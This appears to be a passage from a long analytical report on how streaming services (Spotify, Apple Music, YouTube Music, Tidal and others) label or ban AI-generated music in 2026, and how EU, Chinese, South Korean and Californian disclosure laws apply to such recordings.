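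The cartoon in the last row avoids the badge because Spotify's rule covers only "photorealistic" images. This limit is sensible because people don't mistake a drawing for a photograph of a singer, and cartoon bands existed long before AI music. But an uploader could avoid the badge by replacing an invented singer's portrait with an illustration or a logo, without changing the music.

Uploaders also have little reason to declare a persona early. Spotify stops recommending the profile whether the artist declares it or a reviewer finds it, so waiting to be caught adds little more than the word "Likely" to the badge. Reviewers start with profiles that have large audiences, so a new persona is least likely to be caught when it most needs recommendations to find listeners. The badge should work better on invented artists who are already popular, and Spotify expects its thresholds to cover "the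 vast majority" of the profiles that people visit.

Spotify introduced a separate "Verified by Spotify" mark for real artists in April 2026. At launch, profiles that appeared to mainly represent AI-generated artists were not eligible. By August, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, which it said represented more than 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for.

The July scheme has no mark for human-made music comparable to Spotify's artist verification. A listener who searches for an artist on Spotify and finds no verification mark has some reason to be suspicious, but the mark is evidence only about the artist, not about each recording. Houghton notes that musicians who use AI as a tool can stay verified, so a verified singer's next single could still have AI-generated accompaniment.

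### What Spotify's October figures count

Spotify published a progress update on 20 October. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026), the company had by then put badges on thousands of profiles, taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations, and removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" from the service.

The 75 million is almost certainly an old number. Spotify used it in September 2025 for the previous twelve months. Tubefilter (2026) reports that a Spotify executive used it again in July 2026, for removals "in a 12-month period", without saying which one. There are three ways to read its return in October:

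- Spotify removed another 75 million tracks in the second year, which would make about 150 million in two years.
- The figure is a running total, in which case Spotify removed hardly any spam after September 2025, even though it was introducing a new spam filter.
- Spotify repeated its 2025 figure.

The third possibility is the most likely. The first would require the same rounded number in each of two years, and a company that had removed 150 million tracks would probably have said so. Houghton dates the removals both to "the last year" and to "earlier this year", but gives no new count with either phrase.

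The figure of 50 million tracks seems to be new. It covers spam of all kinds, not only AI music. Most of the tracks remain searchable in Spotify's catalogue, but Spotify no longer promotes them.

Spotify said it finds these tracks by combining listeners' behaviour, upload patterns, metadata and several outside companies' AI detectors. It warned that detection "has limitations" and will get harder as generators improve. This approach avoids punishing a musician for one detector's mistake. It also gives Spotify some evidence about which recordings are AI-generated, but Spotify does not share that evidence with listeners, who see an AI credit only if the artist asked for one.

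### Apple's single label

Apple's policy on recordings went further than Spotify's. On 20 August 2026, Apple emailed suppliers that its AI tags, optional since March, would become compulsory wherever AI made "a material portion of the content". It also promised to show the tags to listeners "later this year" as "Made With AI" labels, according to the email quoted in *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026).

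Apple's rule includes "AI-platform-generated" content, which Apple defines as "anything that is primarily derived from a generative AI service" (quoted in Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs*, 2026). This definition is close to what most people would understand by "AI-Generated". Apple gives these tracks the same label as recordings in which AI made only a material part.

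The single label also covers more kinds of work than the two July labels. Alston reports that it applies to music, compositions, artwork and videos. A band that performs a song with AI-written lyrics would have to declare them if they are a material portion of the composition, and the recording would then be labelled "Made With AI", although it needs no label under the July scheme.

The six-part song from earlier sections, which has 64 possible combinations of human and AI work, shows how much the two schemes differ. The comparison assumes that the lead vocal, main instruments, lyrics and composition are each a material portion, that backing vocals and minor instruments are not, and that everyone declares honestly.

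| July 2026 label | Combinations | "Made With AI" on Apple Music | No label on Apple Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Generated | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| AI-Assisted | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Apple would label 60 of the 64 combinations. It would miss three "AI-Assisted" combinations, in which people wrote and led the song and AI was only in the background. These are the recordings that the second July label seems to describe best. If Apple does treat AI backing vocals and minor instruments as material, it would label 63, all but the entirely human song.

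Apple's "Made With AI" label is broader and less detailed than the July labels. It would be more useful to a listener who wants to avoid any substantial use of AI. It won't help someone who wants to know whether a person is singing, unless Apple also shows which tag the label is based on.

Enforcement is the weak point. The day after the email, Belfiore (2026) noted in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* that Apple had specified neither a date nor a way of checking declarations. Apple has built a detector that could check some of them, but MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) reports that it still relies on suppliers to disclose AI. Apple responded to the untagged tracks in the leaked report by asking suppliers to add the tags, and a supplier who expects nothing worse has little to lose by leaving a tag out.

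Apple's labels don't appear to have gone live by early December. Apple had promised them for "later this year", which gave it until the end of the month. On 24 November, MacRumors' *Tidal Bans AI Music, While Apple Music Sticks to Labels* (2026) contrasted Apple's policy with Tidal's new ban.

Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, calls Apple's decision "surprisingly consequential" but points out that few people were playing these tracks. Barmack also argues that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. If so, Spotify's badge may affect listeners more than Apple's label, because the badge shows that there is no artist behind the music.

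### YouTube's higher threshold

YouTube Music began introducing its own label on 14 October 2026. The label appears on the player screen, which most listeners see far more often than the credits. YouTube applies it to songs "created primarily using generative AI" (quoted in Li, 2026, *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*). The main YouTube app is due to get the label too.

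YouTube's "primarily" resembles the July definition of "AI-Generated", which refers to the "primary portion" of a recording's creative elements. However, YouTube's example is a song for which a generative model created "the composition and vocals". Under the eight organisations' definition, an AI lead vocal alone makes a recording "AI-Generated", and the composition doesn't count.

A complete song from Suno meets both tests. But suppose a woman writes a song, her band plays it, and an AI voice sings it. The July label would be "AI-Generated". Under YouTube's test, it is unclear whether AI was the primary creator, because people wrote the words and tune and played the instruments. YouTube has no second label for such a case, so the track would get either the same label as the Suno song or none. McNeal (2026) also notes, in *Hate AI songs?*, that music with minimal AI use could go unlabelled.

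McNeal reports that tapping the label can bring up the sentence "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." This wording doesn't distinguish a song generated entirely by AI from a human performance altered with AI, a distinction the July definitions try to make. The sentence may come from YouTube's existing labels for video, since the music labels follow the same principles.

YouTube combines information from its music partners with its own tools for identifying AI, so it may label a recording even if the uploader doesn't disclose the use of AI. Creators can correct a label they think is wrong under the principles for video that YouTube published earlier in the year, but they can't remove it if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if the file's metadata identifies it as fully AI-generated. Independent musicians would presumably want the same right for songs, though a distributor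 may have to make the correction.

ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) reports that YouTube is also developing a filter that would let listeners exclude AI music. Deezer already has one. A labelling mistake harms artists more with a filter than with a label alone, because listeners who have turned the filter on will never hear the wrongly labelled song and so can't question the label.

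### Stores and services that ban AI music

Some companies excluded AI music instead of labelling it. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell recordings directly to fans, announced a ban in January 2026, according to Stereogum's *Tidal Says It Won’t Monetize AI-Generated Music* (2026).

Tidal moved from labels to a ban within five months. It started tagging wholly AI-generated tracks and withholding their royalties on 15 July, then announced on 24 November that it would start removing them on 9 December. MacRumors reports that Tidal will remove about 29 million tracks and expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 more each day. In the 90 days before the announcement, Tidal had flagged 43% of new uploads as AI-generated.

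Those figures imply that Tidal receives roughly 190,000 tracks a day, close to what Deezer's numbers suggest for its own service. At the current rate, 29 million is about a year's worth of AI uploads. The earlier policy had already taken away the royalties, so if the uploads continued at this rate, many uploaders either didn't care about income from Tidal or were sending the same tracks to every service.

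The July labels are still useful on services that ban recordings made entirely with AI, because the "AI-Generated" label also covers tracks with an AI singer and a human band. Such a track could stay on Tidal with no badge, and listeners might reasonably assume that a service that bans AI music has no AI singers.

Beatport, an online store that mainly sells dance music to DJs, has the policy most like the July scheme. In August it said it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones, so it at least recognises two categories. Stereogum's report doesn't connect this policy to the July definitions, and Beatport would have trouble applying them literally because much dance music is programmed instead of played.

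Stereogum also lists Qobuz among the companies that ban AI music, but Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* says that Qobuz tags AI tracks and removes only those that impersonate artists or manipulate streams. The second account is more specific and probably accurate.

### Where each service stood in December 2026

Amazon Music had announced nothing by 21 August, according to Stereogum. In October, Houghton wrote that Amazon and Apple require strict metadata tags and proof of consent for training data before they accept a track. Houghton cites no source, and Apple's published rules for its tags cover disclosure, not training, so the claim is weak evidence that Amazon has a labelling policy. SoundCloud does not appear to have endorsed the July labels. It also isn't among the members that DiMA names, so Davies' statement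 may not represent it.

These differences matter most for recordings that mix human and AI performances. Suppose the woman whose band plays her song while an AI voice sings it declares this honestly and appears on her profile as herself. Spotify would show no badge, but it would show an AI vocal credit if her distributor takes part in the test. Apple would eventually show "Made With AI", and YouTube might show its label. Deezer's detector could miss the AI voice under the human instruments, and Tidal would probably accept the track without a badge. A listener could therefore find the same recording labelled on one service and unmarked on another, even though nobody had lied about it.

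The table lists each company's position and the date of the latest evidence for it. "Own scheme" means the company labels, tags or bans AI music under its own rules and has not announced that it will use the July labels.

| Service | Position | What it does or plans | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Own scheme | Voluntary AI credits for recordings; "AI Persona" badges for profiles | 20 October 2026 |
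| Apple Music | Own scheme | Compulsory tags; visible "Made With AI" labels planned for 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| YouTube Music | Own scheme | Label on songs made primarily with AI; filter in development | 15 October 2026 |
| Deezer | Own scheme; supports a common framework | Tags based on detection; switch to hide AI music | 20 October 2026 |
| Tidal | Own scheme | Tags now; ban on wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December | 24 November 2026 |
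| Qobuz | Own scheme | Tags based on detection; removes impersonation and fraud | 10 July 2026 |
| Bandcamp | Own scheme | Ban | 21 August 2026 |
| Beatport | Own scheme | Ban on fully AI-generated songs; tags for AI-assisted ones | 21 August 2026 |
| Amazon Music | Nothing announced | No confirmed labelling policy | 21 August 2026 |
| SoundCloud | No adoption known | No confirmed labelling policy | No dated evidence |

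## The labels and the laws on AI disclosure

The eight organisations wrote in IFPI and RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program* that the labels support "compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions". They named no law and did not claim that an artist who uses the labels will meet every legal duty. How much a label helps depends on whether the law binds the company that makes the AI tool, the person who publishes its output or the platform that distributes it. Toolmakers have most of the duties, and a label on a finished track does not help them fulfil those duties.

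### The laws in force

The table covers the EU, China, South Korea and California. Their laws all apply to audio, but none is specific to music.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | What they have to provide | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Toolmakers | AI-generated or substantially altered content | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older tools |
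| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and companies that publish AI content professionally | A "deep fake" | A clear notice, with a lighter rule for art | The same | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Toolmakers, publishers and platforms | AI-generated content | A notice that people can see or hear, and metadata | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI products or services | AI output, especially if realistic | A notice, with a lighter rule for art | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 |
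| California's SB 942 | Toolmakers with over 1 million monthly users | AI-generated or altered images, video and audio | A hidden record, an optional visible notice and a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Large online platforms | Origin data in the files they distribute | A display of what the data shows | $5,000 per violation per day | 1 January 2027 |

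The EU fines are less threatening to most uploaders than they look. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is *lower*, according to guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published ten days after the labels. A self-employed musician with a turnover of €50,000 would probably face a fine of at most €1,500.

California counts each day as a separate violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 853. A toolmaker that broke one rule for a year could owe about $1.8 million in penalties. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for them, not musicians or listeners.

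### What toolmakers must do in the EU

Under Article 50(2), a company such as Suno has to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The European Commission gives a song as an example of such output and includes instrumental music in its definition of audio. The requirement also covers content that mixes AI and human material, but not noise removal, equalisation or other standard editing. These exceptions roughly match the minor uses that ARIA ignores for the Australian charts.

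The duty to mark output was due to start for every tool on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave tools already on the market until 2 December. The Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the grace period covers only machine-readable marking. Publishers get no extra time, and a song generator launched in September must mark its output from the first day.

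Toolmakers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Its main marking methods are digitally signed metadata and inaudible watermarks, while fingerprinting is optional. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the European Commission's (2026) published list did not include Suno or Udio. Both companies still have to obey the law, but must show in some other way that their marking is good enough.

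Suno said in July that it was investing in watermarks that would help artists disclose their use of AI. The law also requires toolmakers to give people who may hear the output a way to detect the mark, and the Commission lists online platforms and rightsholders among those who should benefit. Streaming services and record companies should therefore be able to identify marked tracks even if the uploader hides the use of AI.

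For mass uploads, this duty could achieve more than the July labels, because it doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. But listeners won't see anything unless someone checks the file and chooses to display the result.

### When an AI singer is a "deep fake"

Publishers have a separate duty to disclose deep fakes. The AI Act defines a deep fake as any picture, sound or video that AI made or altered, if it resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and people would wrongly take it for authentic or truthful. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which is usually an imitation of a real person.

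The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to cover resemblance to someone who *could* plausibly exist, even though the word seems to exclude an invented singer. Its definition of "persons" includes realistic AI-generated personas, as well as characteristics such as a person's voice or performance. An invented voice that sounds human would meet this part of the definition.

The remaining question is whether people would wrongly believe the recording is authentic. The Commission treats the involvement of real human beings as part of authenticity, and gives fully AI-generated film actors as an example likely to mislead an audience. A convincing AI singer on an ordinary pop release seems very similar. The answer could be different for a cartoon character's song, because the Commission exempts AI voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about who is speaking.

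Reed Smith's *Always read the label* says the EU concept of a deep fake is considerably wider than what most businesses and consumers mean by the term. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Until it does, a cautious publisher would treat a realistic AI lead vocal as a deep fake.

AI instruments are harder to classify. An AI guitar solo might count if listeners would believe a guitarist played it, since the Commission includes "performances" in its list of characteristics, but the Commission gives no example of this kind. The July definition is clearer because a key instrumental part generated by AI is enough for the "AI-Generated" label, whether or not anyone would mistake it for a human performance.

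Two groups of recordings need no notice in the EU even if they contain a deep fake:

- **Recordings made for purely personal purposes.** A hobbyist who shares AI songs with friends is exempt. Someone who regularly earns money from them is not.
- **Recordings made before 2 August 2026.** The AI cover of "Like a Prayer" was already in the Australian charts in May, so its producer doesn't have to label it.

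### The lighter rule for music

The AI Act has a milder requirement for deep fakes in "evidently artistic" or creative works. Publishers still have to disclose them, but in a way that does not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The European Commission counts music as an artistic form, and one example it gives is AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists. The milder requirement does not cover purely commercial works, so an advertisement with an AI singer might not qualify.

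For songs in an app, the code of practice allows an icon next to the audio, as long as listeners can see it without taking any action. One of the July icons beside the track title could meet this standard. Spotify's AI Credits probably wouldn't, because a listener has to open them. A record company can put the notice for a CD or vinyl record on the packaging.

Smart speakers often have no screen to show a label. For audio without a visual display, the code requires a short spoken disclaimer at the start, or another sound that the publisher has explained to the public. An announcement before every AI song could easily spoil the listening that the lighter rule is meant to protect. The EU plans to develop an audio version of its icon, but the eight organisations proposed nothing for listeners who can't see a screen.

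### The lower-case icon

The European Commission published the code on 10 June, a month before the music organisations announced their labels. An icon complies with the code only if its main visual element is the capitalised letters "AI", both of the same height. The icon for "AI-Generated" meets this condition, but the icon for "AI-Assisted" does not, because its "ai" is in lower case.

This matters when an "AI-Assisted" recording contains a deep fake. Suppose a man sings a song and software converts his voice into a famous singer's. By ARIA's reading, the recording is "AI-Assisted" because a human performed the lead vocal. Under EU law it is almost certainly a deep fake, and the lower-case icon would not satisfy the code. Printing "AI-Assisted" in full might satisfy it if the capital letters are prominent enough.

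The EU has three free icons of its own. Two combine "AI" with the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED", and the third is a basic version to which publishers can add text. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with a word more easily than those without. These results suggest that services should print the labels' names beside the July icons.

The EU's labels also divide recordings differently from the music industry's. "GENERATED" is for content made entirely by AI, and "MODIFIED" is for content partly changed by AI. A human band with an AI singer is "AI-Generated" in the July scheme but fits "MODIFIED" better in the EU's. An earlier draft of the EU code was closer to the industry's wording. It had categories for "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content*, but it still limited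 the first to works with no human-authored element.

### Publishers depend on the streaming services

A publisher meets the EU's disclosure duty only if listeners see the notice, but the AI Act doesn't require streaming services to show it. The European Commission says platforms that only distribute other people's content are not responsible under Article 50, though it strongly encourages them to preserve labels and marks.

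The July scheme leaves display to the services as well. An independent singer could correctly declare her recording "AI-Generated" and still risk breaking the law if Spotify doesn't display the label. The Commission expects publishers to take proportionate steps to prevent this, such as putting conditions in their contracts with distributing partners. Universal can negotiate such conditions, but an independent singer has to accept her distributor's standard terms. She could instead add the icon to her cover art if the service's artwork rules allow it.

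YouTube has a further duty because it is a "very large online platform" under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Such platforms must reduce certain risks to society, and one way they can do so is by prominently marking deceptive audio and video. The act doesn't require these markings on every AI song.

### China's rules for platforms

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go furthest, since they bind toolmakers, publishers and platforms. A toolmaker must add a notice that people can perceive, and metadata containing the toolmaker's name or code and a reference number for the content. For audio, the notice can be a spoken message, a rhythm or a sign on the player's screen. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

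A musician who doesn't want Morse code in a song can ask the AI tool's maker for a file without it. The maker may agree if the musician accepts responsibility for labelling, but has to keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who then publishes the song online has to declare that AI generated it.

Platforms have to check the metadata and choose a notice according to the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it tells the public |
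|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies AI | AI generated the content |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the uploader | AI may have generated the content |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The platform suspects that AI generated the content |

The July labels include no option for uncertain cases, because the eight organisations assumed that an informed person would apply them. A service that relies on detection software could benefit from a "suspected" label, which would be fairer to a musician whose recording the software had wrongly flagged because it would not present a guess as a fact.

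### South Korea exempts most musicians

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that provide AI products and services to indicate that AI generated the output, and to give a clear notice if artificial sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. As in the EU, the notice for an artistic work can take a form that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of it.

Government guidance treats musicians and film-makers who only use an AI tool as users, not as AI businesses. If a singer makes a track with Suno and releases it in Seoul, the act therefore requires Suno to label the track when it gives it to her, but she has no duty to label it herself. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so the rules have had little force in 2026.

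### California and the proposed US law

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942) requires a large AI toolmaker to put a hidden record in the images, video and audio its system generates. The record gives the company's name, the AI system and version, and the time of creation. The toolmaker must also offer users the option of adding a visible or audible notice, and provide a free detection tool that lets anyone check whether its system made or altered a file. The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but the California Legislature (2025) postponed it to August to match the EU's timetable.

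The postponement was part of AB 853, which also adds duties for platforms from January 2027. According to LexBlog, platforms must detect origin data in the content they distribute, show users whether the data indicates AI use, and let them inspect it. The California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* also prohibits platforms from knowingly removing the data, to the extent technically feasible.

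These duties may not apply to most music services. AB 853 defines a large online platform as a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or a search engine, with more than 2 million monthly users. YouTube probably qualifies, but it is doubtful whether Spotify or Apple Music does. According to CalMatters, a 2026 bill, AB 2713, proposed to confirm that platforms can ignore data that doesn't follow widely adopted technical standards.

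The AI Labeling Act, a federal bill, would go further by requiring toolmakers to attach both a visible disclosure and a machine-readable record to AI content. Three senators introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to Youbeat's *The Music Industry Just Proposed a Standard for Labeling AI Tracks* (2026). Large platforms would have to flag AI content and could not remove the disclosures. The bill counts a platform as large if it has at least 10 million monthly US users or takes in over $1.5 billion a year. Spotify easily qualifies, but the bill was only a proposal.

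No federal law in force appears to require an artist to label an AI recording. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but that law doesn't cover songs and exempts audio advertisements.

### One song with two AI voices

In the earlier example, a woman's band plays a song she wrote, and an AI voice sings the lead. Suppose she regularly earns money from music and made the recording with a popular tool in September 2026. The July label is "AI-Generated" whether the voice is an invented one that sounds human or an imitation of a famous singer who never agreed to it.

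| Law | Invented voice | Imitation of a real singer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The toolmaker marks the audio; she probably has to display a notice | The toolmaker marks the audio; she has to display a notice |
| China | The toolmaker labels it, she declares it, and the platform checks and displays a notice | The same |
| South Korea | The toolmaker gives notice; she has no duty | The same |
| California | The toolmaker adds a hidden record; she has no duty | The same |
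| AI Labeling Act (proposed) | The toolmaker adds a notice and a record; large platforms flag the song | The same |

The label is most useful to her in the EU. If a service shows the black "AI" tile beside the title, the tile should satisfy the publisher's duty for either version. In China, choosing "AI-Generated" on the release form could serve as her declaration, but the platform would still have to check the file and display the notice that Chinese law prescribes.

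In South Korea and California, she can leave the label off without breaking the disclosure laws. Neither she nor her record company can use it to replace the toolmaker's mark in any of these places. Because the label is a declaration, it also can't fulfil a Californian platform's duty to show origin data, which comes from inside the file.

If she puts a photorealistic AI portrait of the invented singer on the cover, EU law may also require a notice for the portrait, because the legal definition of deep fakes includes images. The same goes for a music video. The July scheme covers neither, so she would have to use the EU's icon or design her own.

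Disclosure laws treat the two versions almost identically, but the imitation could cause her far more serious legal trouble. According to the code, anyone who labels a deep fake must still get any consent that other laws require. China's Civil Code protects people's voices. In the United States, Tennessee's ELVIS Act has let singers take action against unauthorised AI imitations since 2024, and the proposed NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide.

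Record companies also have imitations removed. Youbeat reports that by March 2026 Sony Music had asked platforms to take down more than 135,000 songs in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate its artists. An accurate "AI-Generated" label would not have made those songs acceptable or told listeners that the famous voice was a copy.

### The case for leaving labels to the industry

An industry can agree on labels faster than a legislature can pass a law, but the music industry has been slow to put its labels in front of listeners. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Article 50 began to apply more than five years later. ARIA built a chart rule on the industry's July definitions in less than seven weeks. But no streaming service had adopted the labels by early December, when the EU's rules were already in force.

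The best argument for the industry's approach is probably that it offers a single global vocabulary. Artists usually release a recording in many countries on the same day, and the laws above classify AI content differently. A musician would not need a lawyer to fill in a release form if the two labels meant the same thing everywhere. But the scheme can't override local law. As long as the lower-case icon doesn't meet the EU's code, a company that uses it may need a different icon in Europe. The services' own labels have already made the vocabulary less uniform.

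Supporters of a voluntary scheme can also appeal to artistic freedom. Musicians have never had to tell the public how they made a record, and some will regard a compulsory notice as an official warning about their art. Suno's wish to leave disclosure decisions to artists and platforms fits this argument. In the United States, a law requiring artists to label their recordings would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

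The EU and South Korea partly address this concern by letting artists disclose AI use unobtrusively, and neither bans its use. A small icon restricts artists much less than the decision by Tidal, a private company, to pay no royalties on wholly AI-generated tracks.

Voluntary definitions are also easier to change. IFPI and its partners designed their labels "to evolve as technology and requirements change", and they could fix the meaning of "key" or the lower-case icon without new legislation. But some legal rules are flexible too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page says officials will review the code at least every two years. Companies that gain or lose money from the industry's definitions will help decide any changes to them.

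### The case for legal duties

The main argument for a law is that it covers people who would never disclose their use of AI voluntarily. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the EU's digital rules, said Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they hear. That right would mean little if it depended on uploaders choosing to disclose, particularly when staying silent is often more profitable.

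Enforcing a disclosure law still requires finding the people who break it. An anonymous uploader can ignore Article 50 as easily as the July guidelines, and a national authority has little chance of tracing the people behind thousands of invented artist names. This is a good reason to put duties on the makers of AI music tools, because a few companies generate much of the music and are much easier to find. The EU's marking rule also applies to open-source AI systems, but it will be difficult to enforce against software that people run on their own computers.

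Laws also carry penalties, which the July scheme lacks. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to a company the size of Google, but not to a small uploader. The operator in the earlier example earned about $85,000 from bot plays. If that were the operator's whole turnover, the fine under the EU's limit would be at most about $2,550. A service takes away more than that when it withholds the royalties, so private rules such as Apple's and Tidal's may affect small uploaders more than the law does. But Tidal can change its policy at any time, while a legal duty applies whichever service the uploader uses.

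Public accountability is harder to reproduce in a private scheme. In the EU, anyone can complain to an authority about a missing notice, courts can review the authority's decision, and the public can read the guidelines it applies. More than 187 participants, including rightsholders, helped draft the code. The July scheme has no complaints procedure. But a right to complain is useful only if the authority has time to act, and officials who also deal with political deep fakes and fraudulent adverts may not prioritise an unlabelled pop song.

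Law is better suited than voluntary labels to making a few large toolmakers mark their output. But no general AI law is likely to define a "lead vocal" or a "primary instrument", which the music industry is better placed to do. It would be sensible to require marking and display by law and let the industry supply the categories.

### Preparing for the law or shaping it

The eight organisations present their scheme as preparation for legal requirements, saying it supports compliance with them. Youbeat similarly calls the scheme and the proposed US law "structurally complementary", because the industry can start at once and a law could later make disclosure compulsory.

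None of the eight has proposed the labels as a substitute for legislation. But a voluntary scheme can weaken the demand for a law, as the Parental Advisory logo did in 1990. The July labels could likewise weaken demand for the AI Labeling Act if the large services adopt them, although this is speculation and nobody appears to have given it as a motive.

The labels could influence how the EU's disclosure law applies to music, though they can't replace it, as it is already in force. The code allows signatories and their trade associations to write good practices for their own sector, as long as these are public and consistent with the code. A music version could define when an AI vocal needs a notice and where an app should put it. The code also provides for a task force to improve the EU icon, and the European Commission planned to launch it in September.

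The industry doesn't seem to have taken this route so far. The list of signatories on 18 November did not include IFPI, the three major record companies, Spotify or Deezer. If they join, the obvious first issue to settle is the lower-case "ai" icon, because either the music industry will have to redraw it or the EU will have to relax its rule.
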